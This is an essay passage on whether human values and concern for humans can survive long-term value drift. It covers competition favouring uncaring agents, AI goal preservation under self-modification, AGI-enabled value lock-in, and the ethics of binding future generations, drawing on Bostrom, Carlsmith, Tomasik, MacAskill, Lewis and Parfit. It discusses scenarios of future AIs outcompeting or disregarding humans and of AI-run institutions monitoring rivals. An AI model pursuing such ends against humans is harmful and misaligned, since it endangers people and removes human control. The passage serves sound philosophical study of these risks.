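In *The End of History Illusion* (2013), the psychologists Jordi Quoidbach, Daniel Gilbert and Timothy Wilson studied the personalities, values and preferences of more than 19,000 people aged 18 to 68. They asked people either how much they had changed in the past ten years or how much they expected to change in the next ten. They then compared, for example, what 30-year-olds expected with what 40-year-olds remembered, since both were describing the same decade of life. People of all ages recalled more change than those ten years younger predicted. This underestimate seemed to affect spending too. On average, people would pay $129 to see their current favourite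 band in ten years, but only $80 to see their favourite band from ten years ago play now.

Most of these comparisons were between different people, so some of the gap could come from older participants exaggerating how much they had changed. Predicting no change can also be a sensible guess. A woman who is quite sure she will become either more or less traditional, but has no idea which, may do best to predict that she will stay as she is.

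*Normative based beliefs as a basis for perceived changes in personality traits* (2022) suggests another explanation, that people know fairly well how personality usually develops with age. Its participants, aged 18 to 40, thought they had become more open and extraverted over the past ten years but expected no further change in either trait over the next ten. This roughly matches an earlier meta-analysis, which found that openness rises until adolescence and then stays level until old age. Young adults who expect to stay about as open as they are now may therefore be right. However, individuals can change even when the average does not, and *Personality traits are less stable than people think* cites strong evidence that people's traits continue to develop throughout life, although most people expect their personalities to stay relatively fixed.

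People therefore probably underestimate how much they will change, but by less than the original comparison suggests. None of this research covered concern for humanity, and a decade in one person's life is a poor guide to what might happen over many generations. Still, the research gives us some reason to distrust people who say they could never come to want something else.

### Losing to those who care less

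Concern for humans could also disappear without anyone losing it, if minds that lack it outcompete those that have it. In *The Future of Human Evolution* (2004), Bostrom imagines populations of uploads and artificial minds that can copy themselves and compete for work. In one scenario, they hand over more and more of their thinking to specialised programs that do it more efficiently, until the economy is still busy but nobody in it is conscious. In another, minds that spend time on friendship, jokes and art lose out to minds that only work. Bostrom thinks that preventing such outcomes would require control over the whole population.

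Even a small reproductive disadvantage can have this effect if it lasts long enough. Suppose that 99% of agents care about humans, and that caring causes them to leave 1% fewer successors in each generation than agents who don't care. The ratio of caring to uncaring agents starts at 99 to 1 and shrinks by 1% each generation. After about 457 generations the groups are the same size, and after 1,000 fewer than one agent in 200 cares about humans. The groups would take more than 11,000 years to become equal if a generation lasted 25 years, but only about nine years if the agents were minds that copied themselves once a week.

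The result depends almost entirely on how much an agent gives up by caring about humans. If it gave up only the sunlight that reaches the Earth, less than one part in two billion of the Sun's output, and grew more slowly by the same fraction, the ratio of agents that care about humans to agents that don't would take about 1.5 billion generations to fall by half. But the competition would start on the Earth, where humans occupy much of what the agents want.

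Carlsmith examines this kind of competition in a 2025 talk, *Video and transcript of talk on can goodness compete*. He thinks that human workers will eventually be unable to compete with machines at almost anything. Human values could still survive, because those who do the work don't have to be the ones it benefits. Parents can hire a guard to protect their children, and people might similarly have AIs earn money and fight for them. Carlsmith finds it harder to say whether AIs working for good values would be at a disadvantage against AIs working for other values.

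Carlsmith distinguishes this from races that everyone would like to stop. In an arms race, both countries would prefer to have fewer weapons and spend the money elsewhere, so they have a reason to make a deal. Such deals are often hard to arrange, but he hopes better technology will make them easier.

Christiano has suggested that agents with good values may not be at a disadvantage, because they can copy whatever their rivals do. If someone wants to fill the universe with happiness and a rival wants to fill it with paperclips, both can gather resources in the same way and differ only in how they use them at the end. Carlsmith calls this the strategy-stealing assumption and doubts that it always holds. Good agents may refuse to lie or steal. They may stop to consider whether a plan is cruel, while their rivals carry it out. They may also have fragile humans to protect, and a rival without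 such dependants could exploit that.

His most extreme example is what he calls a locust, an agent that wants only to grow and consume resources as fast as possible. On reaching a new galaxy, it might burn all of it to get to the next one 1% faster. Even a paperclip maximiser would find this wasteful and might agree to a truce, but a locust never would, because waste doesn't bother it.

Carlsmith admits that it is slightly unfair to pick the most troublesome rival from all possible values, and perhaps nobody would ever create a locust. But he also sees a constant pressure in that direction, because agents that come to value money or power for its own sake may gain an advantage over agents that want these things only as a means. Gradual changes of mind and competition would then reinforce each other, since the people whose values had drifted in ways that helped them compete would also become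 the most influential.

A commenter on the talk was less worried about locusts. He argued that distances in space are so vast that whoever reaches a galaxy first could probably defend it with few resources. He put the chance of this at about 80%, so letting locusts run free might lose about 20% of the future's value. This advantage would help a humane civilisation that had already settled a galaxy more than one still racing to reach it, and he acknowledged that a race could favour those who don't stop to reflect.

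Even a future run by locusts might not be entirely bleak. They would need to be intelligent to build spaceships, and Carlsmith thinks any mind that can examine itself may be conscious. They might also find it useful to cooperate with one another. But agents that cooperate only because it is useful have no reason to be kind to beings much weaker than themselves, as humans would be.

### Could a civilisation hold on to its goals?

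To stop this loss of concern, people would have to find a way for a whole civilisation to keep its goals. In *Will Future Civilization Eventually Achieve Goal Preservation?*, Tomasik leans, on balance, towards thinking that this would be very hard, but he grants that it might happen. Future agents will have strong reasons to want it, and it will be easier for minds that can copy themselves exactly. It may also need to happen only once. He compares changing values to a golf ball rolling around a course, which may eventually drop into a hole and stay there until something knocks it out.

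A single AI with its goal written down in one place might protect that goal, but a civilisation may consist of many agents with conflicting aims and no written shared goal. Its overall aims would then change whenever its membership or the balance of power changed. A world government could force everyone to adopt the same values, and it might succeed better than past dictatorships if it could edit rebellious impulses out of digital minds. But the ability to edit minds would also make it easier to change values, by accident or on purpose. Human values have stayed partly stable because human brains are similar and evolve slowly, and neither would be true of digital minds.

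An AI that improves itself could also lose its original goals through error. Tomasik quotes Yudkowsky's argument that an AI which doesn't prove its changes correct is bound to go wrong somewhere in a billion successive modifications, because each has its own chance of failure. If that chance were one in a billion, the AI would have a 37% chance of keeping its goals through all of them. If it were one in a hundred million, the AI's chance would be about one in 22,000. These figures assume that the AI never repairs an error. It could check itself against a saved copy of its original goals, but this would work only if it still understood the copy as it was originally meant. Tomasik doubts that AIs could prove much about their successors if they had learned their goals in the messy way that today's systems do.

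The economist Robin Hanson thinks designers might be able to protect an AI's values by keeping them in small, separate modules with several backups. He expects the values of such AIs to drift less than human values do, but he doesn't think this would protect the AIs from competition, where an AI that keeps its original purpose can still lose influence to one with a different purpose.

Christiano has offered a more hopeful argument, although he doesn't think it is very likely to be right. Today, rich people have to pay workers and leave their money to children, none of whom fully share their values. If machines did the work and took on their owners' values, someone who started with 1% of the world's resources might be able to keep about 1% as the world grew. Tomasik replies that some investments will succeed and others will fail, as Google and Pets.com did, and that wars and revolutions will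 destroy some fortunes and spare others. Coalitions may also form against whoever seems to be winning. Christiano accepts that the share would stay constant only on average. That might satisfy an investor, but it is less comforting for humanity, because a 1% chance of controlling everything also averages out at 1% and leaves humans with nothing 99 times out of 100.

Tomasik finds it more troubling that the competing values could themselves change. Giving humane people more influence today makes a humane future more likely only if their successors stay humane. He imagines a small mammal 50 million years ago that notices tails getting longer and concludes that the trend will continue forever. People who expect moral concern to keep widening because it has widened over the past few centuries may be making the same mistake. He argues that it would be very surprising if, of all the creatures that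 have lived on Earth over billions of years, twenty-first-century humans were the ones whose values lasted.

This last argument is weaker than it looks, because earlier creatures had no means of fixing their values. Their failure is little evidence about what would happen to the first generation that did. If some generation is going to succeed, it will look special too, and Tomasik's reasoning would have led its members to conclude, wrongly, that it wasn't. But the technology for fixing values doesn't exist yet, and values may change a great deal before it does. Tomasik thinks that even if a civilisation eventually preserves its goals, those goals could by then be almost completely alien to us.

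## Ways to make a value last, and whether the future may be bound

If a civilisation's values could become alien to us before they settle, anyone who wants concern for humans to last has a reason to lock it in early. But later people would have no say in that decision, so even if a method worked, nobody might have the right to use it.

### Could a value last for a million years?

Tyrants and founders of religions have tried to fix other people's values permanently, but they died, and the successors they relied on had their own aims. Lukas Finnveden, C. Jess Riedel and Carl Shulman argue in Forethought's *AGI and Lock-in* (2023) that artificial general intelligence (AGI) could remove both obstacles. By AGI they mean AI that can do any task at least as well and as cheaply as a person. Value lock-in means fixing a set of values so that later agents cannot change it. They think AGI would make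 this technically possible for millions of years, and perhaps for trillions.

The institution they imagine would store whole minds as well as texts, keep copies in many places and use digital error correction to keep every copy exact. When its AIs met a case that the founders had not foreseen, they could start a fresh copy of an original mind, explain the case and ask what to do. The philosopher William MacAskill, in Forethought's *Persistent Path-Dependence* (2025), compares this to conjuring the ghosts of Madison and Hamilton instead of leaving the US Constitution to the Supreme Court. Consulting the original minds would also ease Tomasik's worry that an AI might keep a copy of its goals but no longer understand it, because those minds could explain what they meant.

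However, explaining a new case to an old mind might change its values, just as the order of the arguments might change what the extrapolated Ruth wants. Finnveden and colleagues suggest waking several copies, briefing them differently and following the majority. If each copy independently had a 10% chance of going astray, most of a panel of 11 would go astray only about once in 3,400 cases. But voting doesn't help if the same argument misleads every copy. An institution could guard against that by barring its AIs from considering anything that might change their values, even if this brought philosophy to a halt. Finnveden and colleagues hope that few institutions would do so. Anyone who cared about humans and also wanted to keep thinking about what matters would have to give up that thinking to protect their concern for humans.

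The plan also requires an advanced AI that pursues exactly the goals its designers intend. Finnveden and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make one, though they suspect that enough time and effort would solve this. The institution would also need the backing of most of the world's economic and military power, which it could use to monitor possible rivals. They think little could stop it after that except aliens or the eventual exhaustion of usable energy. They claim only that such an institution is feasible, not that people would want to build it.

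MacAskill describes other ways for values to last. A ruler who never died would not need a successor, and if Stalin had been able to copy his mind, he might have filled the army and the Politburo with copies of himself. Governments could design new people to approve of the regime, which would leave little need for secret police. A zealot could edit his own brain so that no evidence would change his beliefs. MacAskill argues that past upheavals don't rule out values settling permanently, since a roulette ball also bounces unpredictably before it settles. He personally estimates that the expected variance in the value of the future will fall by about a third this century, mostly for reasons other than human extinction or an AI takeover.

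All these techniques would preserve contempt for humans as reliably as concern for them. People who wanted to use the techniques well would still have to decide which values to preserve.

### A request from the year 2300

Suppose that by 2300 most people have modified themselves a great deal, and only 50 million unmodified humans remain. The modified majority feels a special concern for them, as adults do for elderly relatives, and leaves them plenty of land. But this concern has begun to embarrass the majority. Artificial minds who live among them ask why an unmodified human should count for more than an artificial mind, and nobody has a satisfying answer. Nine in ten modified people want a genetic edit, for themselves and their children, that would remove the special concern. They don't want to hurt anyone. They ask the AI that runs the clinics to make the edit.

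The AI's answer depends on what people in our century told it to preserve.

| What people fixed | What they left free | The AI's answer in 2300 |
|---|---|---|
| All present values | Only the means of serving them | No |
| The survival and consent of humans | How anyone feels about humans | Yes, for adults who agree |
| Evolved human nature | Culture, and edits that would work in the wild | It depends on how the edited people would fare as hunter-gatherers |
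| The way values may change | Which values people end up with | Yes, if the wish is really their own |

### Keeping everything

Since most adults today favour humans over other animals, an AI that locked in all present values would protect the special concern for humans and refuse the request. It might never receive the request, because, as Dearnaley points out, such an AI would probably see the change of mind coming and steer society away from it well in advance. He calls this a posthumous veto.

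The veto would cover much more than concern for humans. People in the 2020s have prejudices that many of them would be glad to lose, and they have barely begun to think about uploading or gene editing. In 2300, the AI would settle questions about uploads by consulting people who had never met one. Dearnaley considers averaging the values of everyone who has ever lived, but only about one in fourteen of those people is alive now, and most of the others lived before modern science. He also considers averaging over some recent period, but this would only slow the drift.

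MacAskill also worries that a society that designed its children to share its values could stop making moral progress. Max Planck suggested that science advances as older scientists die and younger ones with better views replace them. Moral progress may work the same way, in which case it needs new people who grow up without too much pressure to agree with their elders.

Present values also include a wish to improve. Someone who would like to be less prejudiced does not want an AI to freeze her prejudices. An AI that locked in all present values would preserve her wish forever but never let anyone act on it, so it could not respect every present value.

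A milder version would let values change but penalize them more the further they moved from those of the 2020s. The AI might then agree to weaken the special concern but not to end it. Somebody would have to set the size of the penalty in advance, and Dearnaley expects that testing any given size would require simulating whole future societies, which he thinks is infeasible.

### Two guarantees

Suppose instead that people fixed only two rules: humanity must continue, and nobody may do anything serious to a human without that human's consent. The AI would then grant the request for every adult who agreed to the edit. Unmodified humans would keep their lives and their right to refuse, but nobody outside their community would be especially fond of them.

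These guarantees might be enough. Most of us live safely among strangers who feel nothing for us, because the law protects us. But the guarantees would have to work without goodwill. If the modified majority controlled the police, enforcement would probably weaken as their concern disappeared. The AI would have to enforce the guarantees itself, even when nine people in ten no longer saw a reason for them. MacAskill thinks countries could even bind one another this way, with a treaty that all their military and police AIs had to obey, if each side could inspect the other's AIs.

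Short rules depend heavily on the meaning of their words. If "human" covers all descendants of humans, the modified majority alone would satisfy the guarantee of survival, and the 50 million could die out. If it covers only people with today's genes, a child with one harmless edit might have no protection. "Consent" is just as difficult, because newborns can't give it and a persuasive enough AI could get all 50 million to agree to their own sterilisation. The guarantees also don't require that humans live well.

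Yudkowsky expected at least three mistakes in a list of ten rights. At that rate, the chance that both guarantees are right is at most about half. A shorter list is less likely to contain a mistake, but any mistake in it would be just as permanent.

### What would survive in the wild

Dearnaley's own proposal bases the AI's goals on human nature. The AI would serve whatever people want at the time and break ties using what humans instinctively like, such as happy children, kittens and gardens. To limit the influence of gene editing and implants, he would count a change to people's values only if the changed people could survive in some natural habitat with Stone Age tools, at least as well as a species that had evolved for that habitat. If they couldn't, the AI would ignore their new wants and serve the ones they would have had without the change.

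Dearnaley applies this test to the edits he considered earlier. Removing the genes for psychopathy fails, because any psychopaths who reappeared would prosper among such trusting people. The AI would therefore still have to count psychopaths' wishes after the last psychopath had died. The edit would pass if it also made people good at spotting and shunning psychopaths. An edit that let people dehumanise only enemies who had dehumanised them first would pass, because he expects tribes with this trait to defeat ordinary ones. Implants that change values nearly always fail, as he intends, because an implant could make someone want nothing but paperclips.

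Applied to the request from 2300, the test would block a kinder edit and allow a more dangerous one. If the edit made people care equally about all beings with the same abilities, tribes with it would probably lose to tribes that looked after their own, so it would fail. If it instead removed only their concern for unmodified humans and left their loyalty to one another intact, it would pass. These tribes might do very well, because they could drive unmodified neighbours off good hunting grounds without regret. The test measures how well a group can look after itself, but in 2300 unmodified humans would need protection from a group they no longer belonged to.

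The test also does little to constrain culture, which Dearnaley leaves free within the limits of human nature. If people learn much of their preference for humans, as Wilks and colleagues suspect, the majority could raise children without that preference and without changing any genes.

Dearnaley thinks evolved values deserve weight because they reflect what a species needed to survive, whereas a designer could have chosen any values. But a woman whose parents had given her an unusual love of mathematics would not love it any less for that. She might reasonably resent an AI that served the wishes of a person she had never been. Dearnaley offers the proposal as a guess and thinks people are nowhere near ready to make such a decision.

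### Rules for changing one's mind

People could also leave future values open and regulate only how they change. Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, argues in *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* that values are malleable, but that only some ways of changing them are legitimate. She thinks AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones. She judges legitimacy by how far people determine the change for themselves.

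A man might take up the cello because he hopes to become someone who loves music. He can't yet appreciate what he is aiming at, but he is shaping his own values, which the philosopher Agnes Callard calls aspiration. Another man might come to hate his neighbours because an app keeps him scrolling by making him angry. Ammann uses recommendation systems to show how this can happen. A system built to predict what people want can improve its predictions by changing what they want.

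Ammann also worries about AI that prevents legitimate change, for instance by making values too explicit. A student who loves history but starts to measure her progress by her grades may stop noticing what grades don't measure. An AI that acted on a precise statement of everyone's values might have the same effect on a whole society. By Ammann's standard, locking in all present values would be wrong even if they were good.

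In *On the Abolition of Man*, an essay about C. S. Lewis, Carlsmith suggests that it also matters whether people consent, understand what they are getting into, and can decline, and how the influence reaches them. He is happy for others to try to change his moral views by offering thought experiments, but not by editing his neurons.

In 2300, then, the AI would have to find out why people wanted the edit. If artificial minds had spent a century quietly nudging them towards it, the AI should refuse. If people had debated the edit, understood it and remained free to decline it, the AI should go ahead, and the special concern would end legitimately. Children are a harder case because their parents would choose the edit for them before birth, although children do not choose their unedited values either. The AI could let adults edit themselves and make children wait until they had grown up.

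Regulating the process cannot guarantee any particular result, because all of Dearnaley's thousand steps could be legitimate and still lead somewhere we would hate. Somebody also has to judge whether a change was self-determined, and the judge will have values too. In a discussion of Ammann's work, one reader observed that powerful people, such as leaders who whipped up jingoism, had caused much of the value change in history for their own ends. Another agreed, and added that nobody can judge the matter from outside, because the same history has shaped what we value and what we can know.

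The 50 million would also have no protection after a legitimate edit. Combining rules about the process with the two guarantees would help, because later generations could then feel however they liked about humans but could not kill them or alter them against their will. This combination seems better than any of the four methods alone, although it would still leave the problem of defining "human" and "consent".

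### Asking instead of binding

People could also try to persuade their successors. In *Epistle to the Successors*, an open letter to future AIs, Chakrabarti (2025) asks them to spare humanity and the ecosystem it depends on. Chakrabarti hopes the letter will end up in AI training data. It revises a 2023 letter whose authors included Häggström and Yampolskiy.

It appeals mainly to the successors' own interests. They might later discover a reason to want humans around, and keeping them could take fewer resources than bringing them back. Aliens might decide whether to trust the successors based on how the successors had treated their makers. The successors might be living in a simulation built to test them. If they expected to create minds of their own, they would also benefit from a norm that creations do not destroy their creators.

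These arguments give successors reasons to keep humans but not to care about them, and the reasons would weaken as successors became more certain of their situation. A successor that knew it was not in a simulation, feared no aliens and had learned everything it wanted from humans would have little reason left to keep them. Chakrabarti expects powerful AIs to be capable of refuting the arguments, and calls the attempt probably quixotic. It might still do some good in 2300, because people who have lost a feeling can still respond to a reason. A letter also leaves its readers free to decide, so nobody needs special authority to write one.

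### Old birds and poultry-keepers

Dearnaley suspects that whether to bind the future is a matter of temperament, and expects a roughly even split between people who like novelty and people who fear it. But there are arguments on both sides. One of the best known is C. S. Lewis's claim in *The Abolition of Man* (1943) that people who shape the values of later generations rule them.

He held that every new power over nature is also a power of some people over others, and of earlier generations over later ones. He imagined a generation that had learned to control human nature completely. Its descendants might have wonderful machines, but that generation would already have determined how they would use them. Only a small minority of that generation would hold the power, so the conquest of nature would mean "the rule of a few hundreds of men over billions upon billions of men".

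Lewis did not object to ordinary upbringing. A Roman father who believes it is noble to die for one's country, and teaches his son the same, passes on a standard he himself obeys. Lewis compared him to an old bird teaching a young one to fly. A father who does not believe it, but finds it useful for his son to believe it, is more like a poultry-keeper, who raises birds for purposes they know nothing about. Lewis thought that planners who saw values as mere natural facts could only treat people in this second way, because they would recognise no standard above themselves. He concluded that rule without tyranny requires a belief in objective value.

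Carlsmith agrees that if there are objective moral truths, it is very important not to lose sight of them. But the unpleasantness of a world without them is no evidence that they exist. If they don't exist, Lewis's argument counts against every parent as well as the planners, because a small child doesn't yet have settled values for a parent to respect.

Lewis also asked how the planners could use their sense of duty to decide whether later people should have one, when the value of duty was itself in question. Carlsmith replies that people's love of joy can be their reason for refusing to turn themselves into lovers of cruelty. They don't need a standard independent of all values to make that choice, just as Gandhi doesn't need one to refuse the pill.

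Carlsmith distinguishes creating a new person from altering an existing one. Suppose you can create either Alice, who will want paperclips, or Bob, who will love joy and be glad to exist. Creating Bob is different from rewiring the brain of an Alice who already exists, and it does not enslave Bob. You can predict that he will choose joy, but nobody forces him to, and he is as free as he would be if chance had given him the same character.

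Altering someone against their will is much harder to justify. Carlsmith thinks it would be permissible to shoot a Nazi with a dart that made him permanently kind, if that were the only way to stop him from killing five children. Using the dart on a neighbour who peacefully stacks paperclips in her garden would be very different. The people of 2300 would resemble the neighbour if they merely felt less for humans than we would like, but the Nazi if they started killing humans.

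Refusing to influence the future would not avoid the problem, because other people or blind natural forces would shape it instead. Carlsmith sees no reason to think either has a better right to do so.

These replies answer the charge of slavery, but Bob's gladness to exist is not enough to show that creating him was acceptable. Carlsmith mentions a dictator who fills the future with happy copies of himself, all loyal to his regime. Every copy would be grateful, yet this still looks like tyranny. One reason is that one man has made a choice that should have belonged to many people, and nobody after him will undo it. Ordinary children grow up, disagree with their parents and raise their own children differently. Lewis was right to fear a generation that shaped its descendants so thoroughly that they could never disagree with it or change course.

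A reader of Carlsmith's essay proposed letting each generation revoke the decisions of earlier ones, but not take that power away from the next. This is a rule about the process of change, and somebody would still have to bind everyone to it, including the people of 2300. We would be ruling them if we stopped them from editing what their children will care about before those children are born. Allowing the edit would let them rule their children, who might be able to reverse it but would have no particular wish to.

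### Descendants with better values

Robin Hanson regards AIs as descendants of humanity, much as future humans are, and complains that people who want AIs to keep present human values are trying to control their descendants. Values have changed a lot over generations and would keep changing without AI, so he thinks the fear of AIs with strange values is largely a fear of the future. Our ancestors would have disliked much about us, but few of us wish they had been able to prevent it.

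That should make us modest, since we are unlikely to be the first generation without serious moral mistakes. But people tend to be glad of whatever values they have, so the citizens of a cruel empire would also be glad their gentler ancestors couldn't stop them. The comparison with our ancestors also leaves out the danger to unmodified humans. Our distant ancestors died long before we could harm them, whereas the 50 million would have to live alongside the people who had stopped caring about them. Hanson has argued elsewhere that sharing laws with future beings matters more than sharing values. That view is closer to the two guarantees than to leaving the future alone.

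Phil Goetz, who writes on LessWrong, thinks today's values and experiences are only the beginning of what could evolve. He objects to having an AI maximise human values, or any other existing set, because this would stop the process and prevent anything better from appearing. An agent that had maximised the values of fish, for example, would probably have left no room for music.

One reader asked Goetz which values he would use to judge the new values better. If he named a standard, such as richness of experience, he would already hold it and could ask the AI to preserve it. Without a standard, calling the new values better would only mean that they came later. The reader added that if people value the evolution of values, an AI that maximises what they value will have to let values evolve. Another reader pointed out that CEV would adopt any new values that Goetz could convince people were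 better.

So openness to better values can be one of the values that people preserve. This answers Goetz's claim that preserving any existing values must stop improvement, but it doesn't fully resolve his worry. We can be open only to values whose merits we could come to see, and the fish might never have seen the point of music, even with a patient explanation. Openness can also conflict with concern for humans, and an AI that preserved both would have to decide in 2300 which came first.

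Some people go further than Goetz and find it odd to resist any change in our values, since different events would have given us different ones. Like the debunking argument, this reasoning would count against every value we hold. Anyone who recommends letting go of a value also has to appeal to another value to explain why.

### The nobleman's promise

An example from Derek Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* (1984) helps test whether earlier values have authority over later ones. A young nineteenth-century Russian nobleman will inherit large estates in several years. He is a socialist and intends to give the land to the peasants, but he knows that his ideals may fade. So he signs a document that will give the land away automatically and can be revoked only with his wife's consent. He makes her promise never to consent, even if he asks her to. He tells her that if he loses his ideals, she should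 think that he has ceased to exist and that the man asking is only his corrupted later self.

In middle age he does ask. Parfit thinks his wife may feel that she made her promise to the young man, and that the older man cannot release her from it.

Many people will want her to keep the promise. But suppose the young man had believed that peasants should own nothing, and had made her promise to block any gift of land in case he later changed his mind. At fifty he is ashamed of this and asks her to release him, and it would surely be right for her to agree. In both cases the young man was sincere and his ideals came first, so coming first cannot be what gives the socialist's ideals their authority. We seem to side with whichever self would treat the peasants well.

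The socialist also binds himself less tightly than he might have. He makes sure his older self can't keep the land, but leaves him free to become conservative, rather than asking a doctor to make him a socialist for life. We could similarly give unmodified humans secure rights to land and energy, while leaving the people of 2300 free to feel about those humans as they choose.

Unlike the middle-aged man, who signed the document when he was young, people in 2300 will not have agreed to anything. This weakens any claim we might have to decide what they should value. It weakens the case for protecting the 50 million much less, because they have a claim not to be killed or robbed even if we never promised them anything.

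The philosopher Richard Pettigrew would not let either of the nobleman's selves decide alone. In Open for Debate's *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2021), he discusses people who don't much want a child but expect they would be devoted to one if they had it. He suggests thinking of such a person as a collective of past, present and future selves, with the present self deciding for them all. Future selves deserve some weight because the decision will affect them, and past selves may deserve some if the present self has benefited from their sacrifices. Pettigrew does not think this determines exactly how much weight each should get.

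Suppose the young nobleman values the gift at 10 and expects his older self to value it at −8. If he gives his own valuation a weight of w and his older self's a weight of 1 − w, he should make the gift if 10w is greater than 8(1 − w), or w is above about 44%. Equal weights would therefore favor the gift, but if he weighted each self by how long it would last, the older self's valuation could easily outweigh his own.

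Pettigrew says that such choices also raise problems for societies that want to shape humanity's far future. One difficulty is that a society's choice affects which values later people will have when they judge it. Suppose we score each option as

w·P + (1 − w)·F

where P is how much present people value the option and F is how much later people would value it if we chose it. If we allow the edit, later people will have no special concern for humans and will be content without it. If we forbid it, they will have the concern and be glad that they kept it. If they would be equally glad in both cases, F is the same for both options and cancels out. The preferences of present people then decide the matter, however little weight we give them.

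Counting the interests of the unmodified humans of 2300 changes this result. They would be alive whichever option we chose, and they would be less secure among people who had no special concern for them. Their interests therefore lower F for the edit, which gives us a reason to protect them that doesn't depend on our own values having come first. But their interests give us no reason to prevent a gradual replacement in which unmodified humans stop having children. Anyone who wanted to bind later generations to prevent that would have to appeal to the value of humanity as a whole.
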